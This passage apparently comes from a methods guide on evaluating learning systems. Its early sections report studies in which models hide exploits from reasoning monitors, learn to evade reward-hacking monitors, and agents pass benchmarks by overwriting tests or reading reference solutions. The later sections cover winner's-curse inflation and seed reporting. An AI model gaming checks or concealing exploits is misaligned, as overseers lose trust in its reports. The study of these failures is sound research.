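Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could gain from a hidden trait only by replicating faster in the normal environment, and Ofria was now measuring that rate. Selection could still respond to the check, but organisms could pass only by not out-replicating their ancestors, which was what Ofria wanted.

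### Training pressure on written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of exploits. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on this reasoning. The estimate comes from an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

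| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to exploits | Fell by 61% of its starting value |
| Features of solutions associated with exploits | Rose by 26% of their starting value |
| Share of exploits that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the terms would have seen a large improvement, while the solutions themselves suggested that exploits were becoming more common.

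The model probably used the terms less often even when it still mentioned what it was doing, so the 61% should not be read as a fall in the number of openly discussed exploits. Out of every 100 exploits at the start, about 89 were open and 11 silent. If the total rose by 26%, in line with the solution features, there would be 126 at the end, 80 open and 46 silent. Open exploits would then have fallen by only 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. A 61% fall in open exploits would require the total to drop by about 45%, and the solution features show no sign of that.

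Google also had a comparable run, close to a control, after thought visibility was removed and the reasoning no longer came under this pressure. Mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in the other run, although comparing two runs can't show how large the effect would usually be.

### Mistakes that training can find

Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor that is a separate program. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used language-model judges and probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activity) as monitors, and penalized the model whenever the monitor flagged an exploit. The model still consistently learned to exploit the reward, and it adopted behaviour that specifically made the monitors less accurate. With a judge, the trained model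 performed slightly better than it had before training, but far worse than a model trained without exploits. With probes, it performed slightly worse than before training.

Less accurate simulated monitors worked better, provided their errors were uncorrelated. For example, if an exploit earns 1 point and detection subtracts 2, a monitor that catches a random 70% of exploits makes their average return 1 − (0.7 × 2) = −0.4 points, however the model words its answers. Another monitor might catch 95% of the model's exploits before training but miss every exploit with a certain wording. Exploits with that wording earn the full point, so training can teach the model to use it every time, and the monitor then catches none of them.

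A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will hold up as a penalty. Random errors are hard to get in practice, since a simulated monitor can start from the true answer and add mistakes, while a real one makes mistakes for reasons that a model can learn. The evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduces environments that include a coding task in which the model can overwrite the tests and a medical chat in which it can gain reward by flattering the user.

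### Benchmarks that age

A check can weaken without anyone training against it, because a better agent may find a fault that earlier agents missed. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) searched 3,810 passing attempts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark for *unearned passes*, in which an agent gets full marks without genuinely solving the task.

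A program first scanned each record for signs such as access to a project's stored history, outside websites or grading files. A language-model judge then read the record and labelled the pass legitimate, unearned, or unearned with a violation. A violation required evidence that the agent had knowingly bypassed the test or made its result misleading, and had affected or meant to affect its own grade. A second judge challenged the verdict by looking for violations in passes labelled legitimate and for weak evidence in the others. If the judges disagreed, another model decided, which changed 7.9% of cases.

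Two of the researchers also labelled 39 records by hand, using the same three labels. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. The eight they disagreed on were probably the hardest, so it is still unclear how well the method works on difficult records.

The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The table lists each company's models from oldest to newest, and the last column is derived from the others.

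| Model | Tasks tried | Passed | Passed with a violation | Other unearned passes | Remaining passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex (OpenAI) | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

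Fable 5.1 scored much worse than Fable 5 on the benchmark, with 36 passes to 52, but much better when passes that relied on a shortcut are excluded, with 32 to 13. The 13 may understate Fable 5's ability, since it might have solved some of the other tasks without a shortcut if none had been available.

Luo and colleagues base their headline rates on tasks that all the compared models passed. Violations rose from 12 of 49 tasks (24%) for Opus 4.7 to 36 of 49 (73%) for Fable 5. Fable 5 alone had a violation on 25 tasks, and Opus 4.7 alone on one. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a single violating pass was enough to count, so the number of attempts can't explain the rise. Anyone relying on an audit of Opus 4.7 would have badly underestimated how many passes by its successor, Fable 5, were unearned.

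The violation rate then fell to 4 of 36 tasks (11%) for Fable 5.1 and 0 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. A selection effect could explain part of the fall, because a model that gives up a shortcut may fail the task and drop out of the comparison. This effect is small for Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 had violations on 24 of the same 36 tasks (67%).

Differences in what the agents could access may also explain both the rise and the fall. Luo and colleagues did not standardise access to project histories or the internet, and many of the violations came from unintended access to reference solutions. They therefore do not attribute the fall to better alignment. On MCP Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, no model's violation rate exceeded 3.8%, so a benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to how much its scores have weakened.

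### Remedies and their costs

**Reserving one measure for reporting** is the only remedy that removes the pressure altogether. The experimenter can still penalise exploits with one monitor and report the result of another, preferably one with different blind spots. However, the experimenter can't act on everything the reserved measure shows. If the experimenter finds an exploit with it and changes the reward until the exploit disappears from that measure, the measure is no longer independent. Repeatedly using it to choose between versions also inflates the winner's score, even if no version has learned to exploit the measure.

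Drawing test conditions from deployment gives a system fewer cues that it is being tested. In Ofria's experiment, randomised inputs stopped the organisms from relying on one fixed set of inputs, but the organisms still used the trait occasionally. Random sampling is also inefficient for rare situations. If a situation occurs once in 1,000 trials, an experimenter needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testing such situations deliberately takes fewer trials but makes the test easier to tell apart from ordinary use.

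**Measuring in the real environment** worked for Ofria because the forbidden advantage existed only there. It requires continuous measurement, and it may detect a problem only after the behaviour has had an effect. Ofria could delete an organism without consequence, but a robot may already have broken something, or an agent may have changed a customer's records.

**Replacing checks that have been used.** Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark tasks and found that a task can remain exploitable after a known exploit is blocked. One repair blocked the recorded route to a protected file, and replaying the old exploit failed. But a readable copy of the file remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Testing a repair therefore requires new attempts by capable agents as well as a replay, which takes more work.

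Scores on a replacement task also can't be compared directly with earlier scores, because the repaired task may be much harder. In another of the three cases, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and three models had passed by finding the original online. Luo and colleagues blocked internet access and gave each model three fresh attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded. They do not yet treat a repaired task as fit for reuse if no agent passes it honestly, since the repair may have made it impossible.

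## Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's score can be too high even when no candidate exploits the measure. Most scores contain some luck, such as an easy starting position or a familiar test question. The candidate with the highest score tends to be lucky as well as good, and the luck does not carry over to the next trial.

### A rising curve without progress

Suppose that every candidate in a population performs equally well. Each measured score is then

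score = true performance + noise

where the noise averages zero, has standard deviation σ and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A typical score is right on average, but the highest of n scores is too high, by an amount that grows with n.

| Equal candidates (n) | Expected excess of the best score | Upper bound, σ√(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
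| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 4.29σ |

Michelen (2019), in *Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin*, notes that the expected maximum appears to have no closed form for general n, so the middle column needs numerical calculation, while the bound is easier to compute. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a probability paper that uses the same bound, adds that independent errors are the worst case when n is large. The scores of close relatives in an evolving population often share some of the same random error, which reduces the inflation.

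Now let 100 individuals evolve for 100 generations with σ = 10. Each has a true performance of 50, and the program scores each once.

| Generation | Scores so far | Population average | Best of this generation | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.1 | 82.4 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 75.1 | 88.5 |

The best-so-far curve climbs by more than 13 points although no individual has improved. It rises quickly and then levels off, as it would if the algorithm were working. In a single run it moves in steps, with about four new records after the first generation. The other two columns stay flat, so plotting either beside the best-so-far curve would show the lack of progress.

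A lucky high score can also block real progress. If the program keeps the record holder with its old score of 88.5, a newcomer whose true performance is 60 has about a 0.2% chance of beating it in one trial. Re-testing the record holder brings its score down, but then a newcomer with one lucky trial can displace a good solution that has been tested many times. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) deals with this by giving each newcomer as many trials as the median kept solution has had.

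### Luck and skill in the winner's lead

Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. If true performance is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the candidates' errors are independent, then

expected inflation = cₙσ² / √(s² + σ²)

where cₙ is the multiple from the first table, such as 2.51 for 100 candidates. With 100 candidates and σ = 10, the winner's lead over the average candidate divides as follows.

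| Spread of true performance (s) | Measured lead | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1 | 0 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 5.6 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 30 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 7.9 |

A measured lead of 25 or 28 points looks impressive, but here it is mostly or entirely luck.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) lists another definition of inflation, which is the winner's score minus the best candidate's true performance. This gap is never larger than the one between the winner's score and its own true performance, because the best candidate's true performance is at least as high as the winner's. It does not show users what to expect from the candidate they have chosen.

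### Fresh trials for the winner

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of trials and measure it on another.

1. Before the search begins, set aside some starting positions, terrains, random seeds or test questions that the search will not use.
2. Run the search and choose a winner by its score on the other trials.
3. Freeze the choice, so that nothing about the winner can change.
4. Score the winner on the reserved trials and report only that score, with its margin of error.

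In the example above, 25 fresh trials would give an average of about 50, with a standard error of 2, instead of 88.5. Averaging the old score with the new ones would reintroduce some of the luck, as would testing the runner-up on the same reserved trials after a disappointing result and reporting the better score.

Running fresh trials for one winner takes little time compared with scoring every candidate carefully. In Verma's runs with a search agent, one validation pass took about 68 minutes and a training step about 50 seconds. For noisy searches, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) recommends scoring every candidate roughly and then re-testing the top 20%, which it estimates takes half the resources of testing every candidate thoroughly. The experimenter still uses the re-test to choose a winner, so the reported score has to come from a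 third set of trials.

Some evolutionary algorithms return an archive of many different solutions, each the best of its kind. Each solution is therefore a winner, and its score is inflated. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) re-scores every solution several times, re-files it by its average behaviour, and reports results only from this corrected archive. When more trials aren't possible, the statistical correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) is an alternative. It gives valid margins of error for the winner even when the candidates' errors are related.

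Re-scoring a program on fresh trials corrects for luck, but not for a score gained by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that use a language model to evolve programs. In one task, a program had to order 100 transactions so that they finished quickly. The evaluator drew a new random workload each time, so Oved and colleagues re-scored the best program from every run. One program still scored 21,277, about four times any earlier result, because it scheduled only one of the 100 transactions and the evaluator didn't check that all of them were included.

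### Random search with the same number of evaluations

Re-scoring shows how good the winner is, but not whether evolution was needed to find it. To test that, the experimenter runs a random search, which generates the same number of candidates independently, scores them in the same way and keeps the best. Unlike a random-selection control, random search has no inheritance, so changes cannot build up over generations. In the example with no progress, random search would also reach 88.5 after 10,000 evaluations, so the evolved population's 88.5 would not be evidence of evolution.

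Gideoni and colleagues ran this comparison on programs written by language models. Their random search asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four. A second baseline, which showed the model a random choice of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, did so on six. A computer can check these results exactly, so lucky scoring can't explain them, although ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

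Of ten data-science competitions, independent sampling matched or beat an evolutionary system called AIDE in two, while the second baseline did so in six. The second baseline's advantage suggests that building on earlier work can help even without selection.

Luck mattered much more when the programs were *scaffolds*, which arrange a series of language-model calls to answer a question. The search methods chose scaffolds by their accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, evaluating each scaffold three times. On the 2025 problems, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every search method. It fell by only about 5 points for a hand-designed majority vote, so harder problems probably explain only part of the larger drop. Scoring the chosen scaffolds ten times on the original problems also gave lower scores than the search had reported, which is direct evidence of selection inflation.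 After this re-scoring, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from random search.

A fair comparison counts every evaluation, including those of discarded candidates. Random search evaluated 50 scaffolds here and ShinkaEvolve about 60, so random search had slightly fewer chances of getting a high score by luck.

### Luck in trials and luck in training

A fresh trial re-tests one trained controller. A claim about a design, such as a robot body or a reward function, also needs new training runs, because the same design can produce a good controller in one run and a bad one in the next.

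Suppose an experimenter trains one controller for each of 100 equally good designs. Luck in training has a standard deviation of 5 points. Trial noise has a standard deviation of 10, but averaging 100 trials per controller reduces it to 1. The winning design's score will be about 12.8 points too high. Fresh trials of the winning controller remove only 0.5 of those points, because lucky training really did make that controller good. The other 12.3 disappear only when the experimenter trains the design again.

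| Claim | Source of luck | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| This controller scores 80 | Starting positions, terrain, sensor noise | The same controller on fresh trials |
| This design trains to a score of 80 | The above, plus the course of training | New controllers trained from new seeds, each on fresh trials |

Zhang's soft robots show how large the second kind of luck can be. The simulator is deterministic, so repeating a trial with the same controller gives the same reward. Yet one of the chosen designs fell from 9.05 to 2.02 when Zhang trained a new controller for it. The new training was twice as long, but that probably didn't cause the drop, since longer training usually helped. The median reward of eight Walker designs rose from 4.36 to 9.26 when training went from 300,000 to 1.2 million steps. The original controller may still earn 9.05 every time, but the body does not reliably train to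 about 9. Several more training runs would be needed to find out which result is typical. Zhang advises retraining a design before building it.

Margins of error can hide this distinction. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language models to work in a computer terminal, gives each model five attempts at every task and repeats the whole evaluation three times. The paper states that the spread in these results describes one fixed trained model. The spread could therefore be small even if the method only occasionally produces a good model.

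### Groups of 11 and 2

The best of a large group tends to score higher than the best of a small one, even if the groups are equally good and every score is exact. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 11 is expected to lie 1.59 standard deviations above the average, and the best of two 0.56.

Zhang compared a search for both reward and wave score with a search for reward alone. In each pair of runs, Zhang took the bodies with nearly the highest reward and compared the best wave score from each method. The two-objective search won in three pairs. In one of them it won by 3.97 to 3.40, but it had 11 bodies in the comparison and the reward-only search had two, which biased the comparison in its favour.

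Zhang then drew two of the 11 at random, 20,000 times, and compared the better of each pair with the winner of the smaller group. The two-objective search won 48.7% of the draws, which is about chance. The other two wins survived the correction, leaving two clear wins in five runs. Fresh evaluation could not have caught this problem, because Zhang had already re-scored all these bodies with three new searches for wave settings.

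Matching the group sizes lets us compare the quality of typical bodies. Reliably producing more good bodies to choose from is also a benefit, but one pair of runs can't show that a method does this.

### Choosing a checkpoint, a setting or a prompt

A held-out score becomes a selection score as soon as someone uses it to choose between candidates. An experimenter who tries five learning rates with each of four batch sizes and saves ten checkpoints from each run has 200 candidates. If they are all equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's held-out score is about 2.75σ too high. Picking the best run, such as the one that reached 80.0% in Mao and colleagues' random-reward experiment, inflates the score in the same way.

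Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect in 75 training runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. They split the test questions in half, picked the best checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points better on the other half, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Picking by validation loss, a common practice, gave worse results on average than keeping the last checkpoint.

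Picking each method's peak score doesn't necessarily change which method wins, because it inflates every method's score. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared peak scores with scores at a fixed stopping point. Picking the peak added 1.98 points to the older methods' scores and 1.71 to the paper's own method. Some of this increase may be real, since checkpoints do differ. The main rankings stayed the same, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

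Prompts can show much larger inflation, because people often test them on few questions. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time for 20 rounds, and keep a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. They also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This is roughly what noise would produce, since a score near 50% has a standard deviation of 12.5 points on 16 questions and 3.1 on 256.

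When Hu and Tang started from an instruction that was already good, the reported gains from the loops with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the held-out questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not solve the problem. One rule chose a prompt on half the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this produced prompts no better than those from keeping the higher scorer. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 fresh questions at the end of a run removed the average bias from the reported improvement, and took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. Single estimates were still typically off by about 6 points, so confirming a small improvement takes several hundred questions.

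Researchers therefore usually use separate data for training models, choosing among them and reporting results. *Credit Where It Matters*, for example, chooses checkpoints on validation tasks and keeps the benchmark for the final scores.

### The reusable holdout

Reserved data runs out if every new decision needs a fresh set, but reusing the same set can inflate the score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout because the holdout had helped to choose the attributes.

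Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training set freely but can query the holdout only through the algorithm. Each query must be for an average between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy.

1. Thresholdout calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
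3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The guarantee applies when the holdout examples are independent draws from the population of interest. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the analyst has asked B questions on which the training average is wrong by more than τ/2. The questions can depend on earlier answers. Their total number can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, n, but B has to grow more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a similar method, treats the limit on B as a weakness.

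The proven holdout sizes are impractically large. If an analyst wants to ask 100 questions with a budget of ten, and wants every answer to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. They chose looser settings in their experiment, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% with only 10,000 holdout examples. When 20 of the attributes really did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

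In an evolutionary search, each new winner's training score is likely to be partly luck, so a noisy search could use up Thresholdout's budget quickly. Thresholdout's guarantee also covers only the quantity the analyst asks about. If an exploit raises the score equally on training and holdout trials, Thresholdout will confirm the high score.

### When the inflation is small

Deterministic scoring removes the inflation if the claim covers only the conditions tested. A mathematical construction that a program has checked exactly will get the same result if it is checked again. But even if a prompt scores 14 out of 16 every time, part of that score may come from the choice of questions. Likewise, a robot's score in a deterministic simulator may depend on its one starting position.

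Inflation is also small when there are few candidates, counting any that went unreported. The winner's expected excess is 0.56σ for two equal candidates and zero for a single candidate fixed in advance. Running more trials per candidate also reduces inflation. With 100 equal candidates, averaging 100 trials for each reduces σ from 10 to 1 and the expected inflation from 25 points to 2.5.

The inflation matters least when true differences are much larger than the noise. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) chose a checkpoint on one part of its test set and scored it on the rest, using 200 different splits. The held-out rates matched the reported ones in every setting. In Hu and Tang's loops, a newer model starting from a one-sentence instruction improved by 37 to 39 points on held-out questions in a classification task, whatever the size of the selection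 set. An error of several points would change the reported size of that gain but not the conclusion that the prompt had improved.

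## Reporting every seed

A claim that a method works needs several training runs, and readers can judge it only if they see the result of every run. Reporting only the best seed inflates the score. An average can also mislead, because some methods either work or fail from run to run, with little in between.

### What a new seed changes

The seed usually determines the starting population as well as the mutations in evolution, and a network's initial weights as well as an agent's early actions in reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek, and the seed set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the training data. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the seed also selects which examples a run draws from a fixed pool. Two laboratories that both report "five seeds" may therefore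 have varied different things, so a report should list what the seed controls.

Running the same seed twice is not replication. If the software is deterministic, the second run copies the first and gives no information about how the method behaves with other random choices. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that fixing the seed does not always control the randomness in hardware and software, so two runs on a GPU may differ. But that difference would reflect only the randomness the seed does not control. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies such sources of randomness one at a time. This helps to locate the variation, but a claim about a method needs a measure of the variation from all sources together.

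In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running body, HalfCheetah, using the same algorithm, TRPO, in every run. When they averaged two groups of five runs, the results looked as if they came from different methods. A statistical test of the difference between the groups gave p = 0.0016.

That p-value is probably too small, because the test covered whole training curves, and successive points on a curve depend on one another. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a test that compares the actual division with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. The warning still holds, since many papers of the time compared methods using five runs or fewer. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) even mentions published code that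 searched for the best random seed.

### Sixty robots from one run

Each of Zhang's smaller evolutionary runs produced 60 soft robots. Half of each generation survived into the next and were the parents of the new robots, so the 60 share ancestors. Zhang writes that treating the 60 as separate observations "manufactures significance". The 1,320 robots in the main part of the study came from 22 runs, and a comparison of search methods must count those runs, not the robots, as its observations.

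A standard formula shows how much the relatedness matters. If m results from one run have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

effective observations = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 60 robots and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it gives fewer than nine.

Language-model experiments can have the same problem. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examines how errors persist in a store of information that an agent writes for itself. In one experiment, eight of 15 runs ended at a low level of error, seven at a high level and none in between. But the 15 runs used only three seeds, with five runs each. A larger sample showed that the seed accounted for 68.8% of the variance, so by the formula above, five runs with one seed were equivalent to 1.33 independent runs, and all 15 to about four. In 220 further runs from 44 seeds, 39 ended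 low, eight in the middle and 173 high. The near-even split in the first experiment was an accident of using only three seeds. This was not apparent from the original data because, with so few seeds, the estimated share of variance due to the seed was only 2.0%.

### How many seeds a gain needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a new method scores higher than an old one. The number of seeds for each method, or arm, is approximately

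n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference between the methods and σ is the standard deviation of the score across seeds. The value of z₁ depends on how often the experimenter will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on how often the test should detect a real difference (its power). A two-sided significance level of 5% gives z₁ = 1.96, and 80% power gives z₂ = 0.842.

Verma applies this formula with σ = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, measured on Verma's own runs. The last column below follows from the same assumptions.

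| True gain | Seeds per arm | Runs in total | Chance of detecting the gain with three seeds per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 32 | 23% |
| 3 points | 44 | 88 | 11% |
| 2 points | 99 | 198 | 8% |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many seeds. For a gain of 5 points, the calculation is 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.05² / 0.05² = 15.7, which rounds up to 16 seeds.

The σ in the formula must measure how much separate runs differ. Neither the spread between checkpoints of one run nor the sampling error from a limited number of test questions measures this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a sampling error of about 3.4 points on their 1,000 test questions. When they trained the same model with three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. That range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been interpreting from single runs.

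Their three runs also show how hard it is to choose the number of seeds from a small pilot. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, so detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per arm. But the 95% interval for the standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points, which corresponds to anything from three seeds per arm to about 400.

Some measurements can need many more seeds than others, even on the same runs. Across the three Greek runs, the share of answers without the requested final line varied from 3% to 41%, while the typical length of the written reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A change in length would have been much easier to establish than a change in accuracy.

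Reducing σ sometimes takes less compute than adding seeds. Verma found that storing each of a model's weights in four bits cut σ to about a third, so the same comparison needed about seven seeds instead of 56. But four-bit storage changes the model being studied, and Verma later withdrew a claim, based on one seed, that the four-bit version performed as well as the original.

### Three seeds against 20

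In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra seeds help on eight simulated tasks in which an agent earns reward while avoiding unsafe behaviour. They trained each baseline method with 20 seeds and calculated 95% intervals from different numbers of those seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training, so their ranking remained unclear.

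On two tasks (moving a robot arm to a target and pushing a block), the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Three runs alone can't show whether they agree by chance, so a narrow interval from them is weak evidence that a method is stable.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of adding seeds comes by the fifth, and they used ten for their main results. That is reasonable advice for estimating an average on the easier tasks. On the hardest ones, the interval was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful, and such failures can easily be absent from a sample of five seeds.

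### Varying the data as well as the seed

For each of three tasks, Sahu and Pandey collected three independent batches of training data for their website-operating agent and trained eight models on each batch, using the same eight seeds for every batch. This design makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the batch, how much from the seed, and how much from neither. The scores count how often the agent took the action the verifier recommended, so they share the circularity described earlier.

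The shares below follow from the standard deviations that Sahu and Pandey report.

| Source of variance | Stopping after an order | Clicking the right form field | Turning on a search filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Training seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Test screenshots | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Remaining differences between runs | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Repeating the evaluation | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

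The search filter was the hardest of the three tasks, with an average score of 0.29 in the grid. Training eight models on one batch of its data would give an average with a standard error of about 0.27, because the batch's strengths and flaws affect all eight. Training each model on a separate batch would reduce the standard error to about 0.13 with the same amount of training. An experimenter who changes only the seed will therefore underestimate the uncertainty if the claim also covers new data. The 48% figure is rough, since three batches estimate the variation between batches about as imprecisely as three seeds estimate σ.

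The batches must also be independent. When Sahu and Pandey drew several smaller samples from one batch, the standard deviation on the filter task was 0.18, compared with 0.36 for independent batches. Three of ten runs on independent data scored below 0.10, but none of the 24 runs on the smaller samples did.

### Runs that either work or fail

On the filter task, ten runs fell into two groups, with about 60% scoring near 0.80 and 40% near 0.09. When Sahu and Pandey trained the same configuration twice, it scored 0.05 and then 0.86.

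The evidence suggests two groups but is not conclusive. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, which misses the usual 5% threshold, although Sahu and Pandey describe it as rejecting a single peak. With five runs, the same test gave p = 0.38. A separate comparison of statistical models favoured two groups more strongly. Sahu and Pandey's estimate of the failure rate is also uncertain, because their fitted model puts 40% of runs in the low group, but elsewhere they put the chance of failure at about 30%.

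Replication overturned two of their own claims:

- **More examples help.** With one seed, the agent's score on another task had risen smoothly from 0.47 to 0.82 as the number of training examples grew from four to 16. Three new samples of data gave averages of 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40, which show no steady rise.
- **Training can't teach the click.** An earlier draft reported zero successes in 14 for the filter task and concluded that the agent could not learn the action. Five seeds then scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76.

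The second case shows that a single failed run can be as misleading as a single success. Sahu and Pandey also estimated that, with variation this large and a true gain of 7.7 points, a comparison of two single runs would point in the wrong direction between a third and 44% of the time.

If a fraction q of runs fail, the chance that n independent runs include no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | Chance that three seeds show no failure | Seeds needed to bring that chance below 5% |
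|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 30% | 34% | 9 |
| 50% | 13% | 5 |

Some experiments have failure rates in the upper part of this table. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a text classifier usually reached 0.97 but sometimes stayed near chance, and about one run in five fell short of the required score. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight language models failed to train properly with the same settings that worked for the other five. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports five usable models from nine seeds and calls this roughly a coin flip. Nine seeds are too few to estimate the rate that closely, since the 95% interval for the success rate extends from 21% to 86%.

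### Ten runs and several summaries

Suppose an experimenter evolves a walking robot ten times and measures how far each run's robot, selected on other trials, walks in a fresh one. These invented distances, in metres, are

0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 7.6, 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2, 8.3, 8.4

| Form of report | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Every run as a point | The ten values above | Nothing about the final distances |
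| Mean and standard deviation | 5.8 ± 3.6 m | No robot walked between 0.8 and 7.6 m |
| Median | 7.85 m | Three runs failed |
| Interquartile mean and bootstrap interval | 6.7 m (about 3 to 8 m) | The results form two groups |
| Share of runs above 5 m | 7 of 10 (95% interval 35% to 93%) | How far the successful robots walked |

The method never produced a robot that walks about 5.8 m, although the mean suggests that this distance is typical. Adding the standard deviation doesn't help much, because a method whose ten robots walked evenly spaced distances from 0.4 to 11.2 m would also score 5.8 ± 3.6 m.

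To calculate the interquartile mean, the experimenter discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. With ten runs, this means dropping two from each end. A bootstrap interval shows how much this average depends on the particular runs. A program draws ten results at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages.

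Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals when comparing algorithms over many tasks, where a few extreme scores can dominate the mean. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, where most papers had used three or five runs. Median scores needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable, and the interquartile mean had much narrower intervals for the same number of runs. They add that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow.

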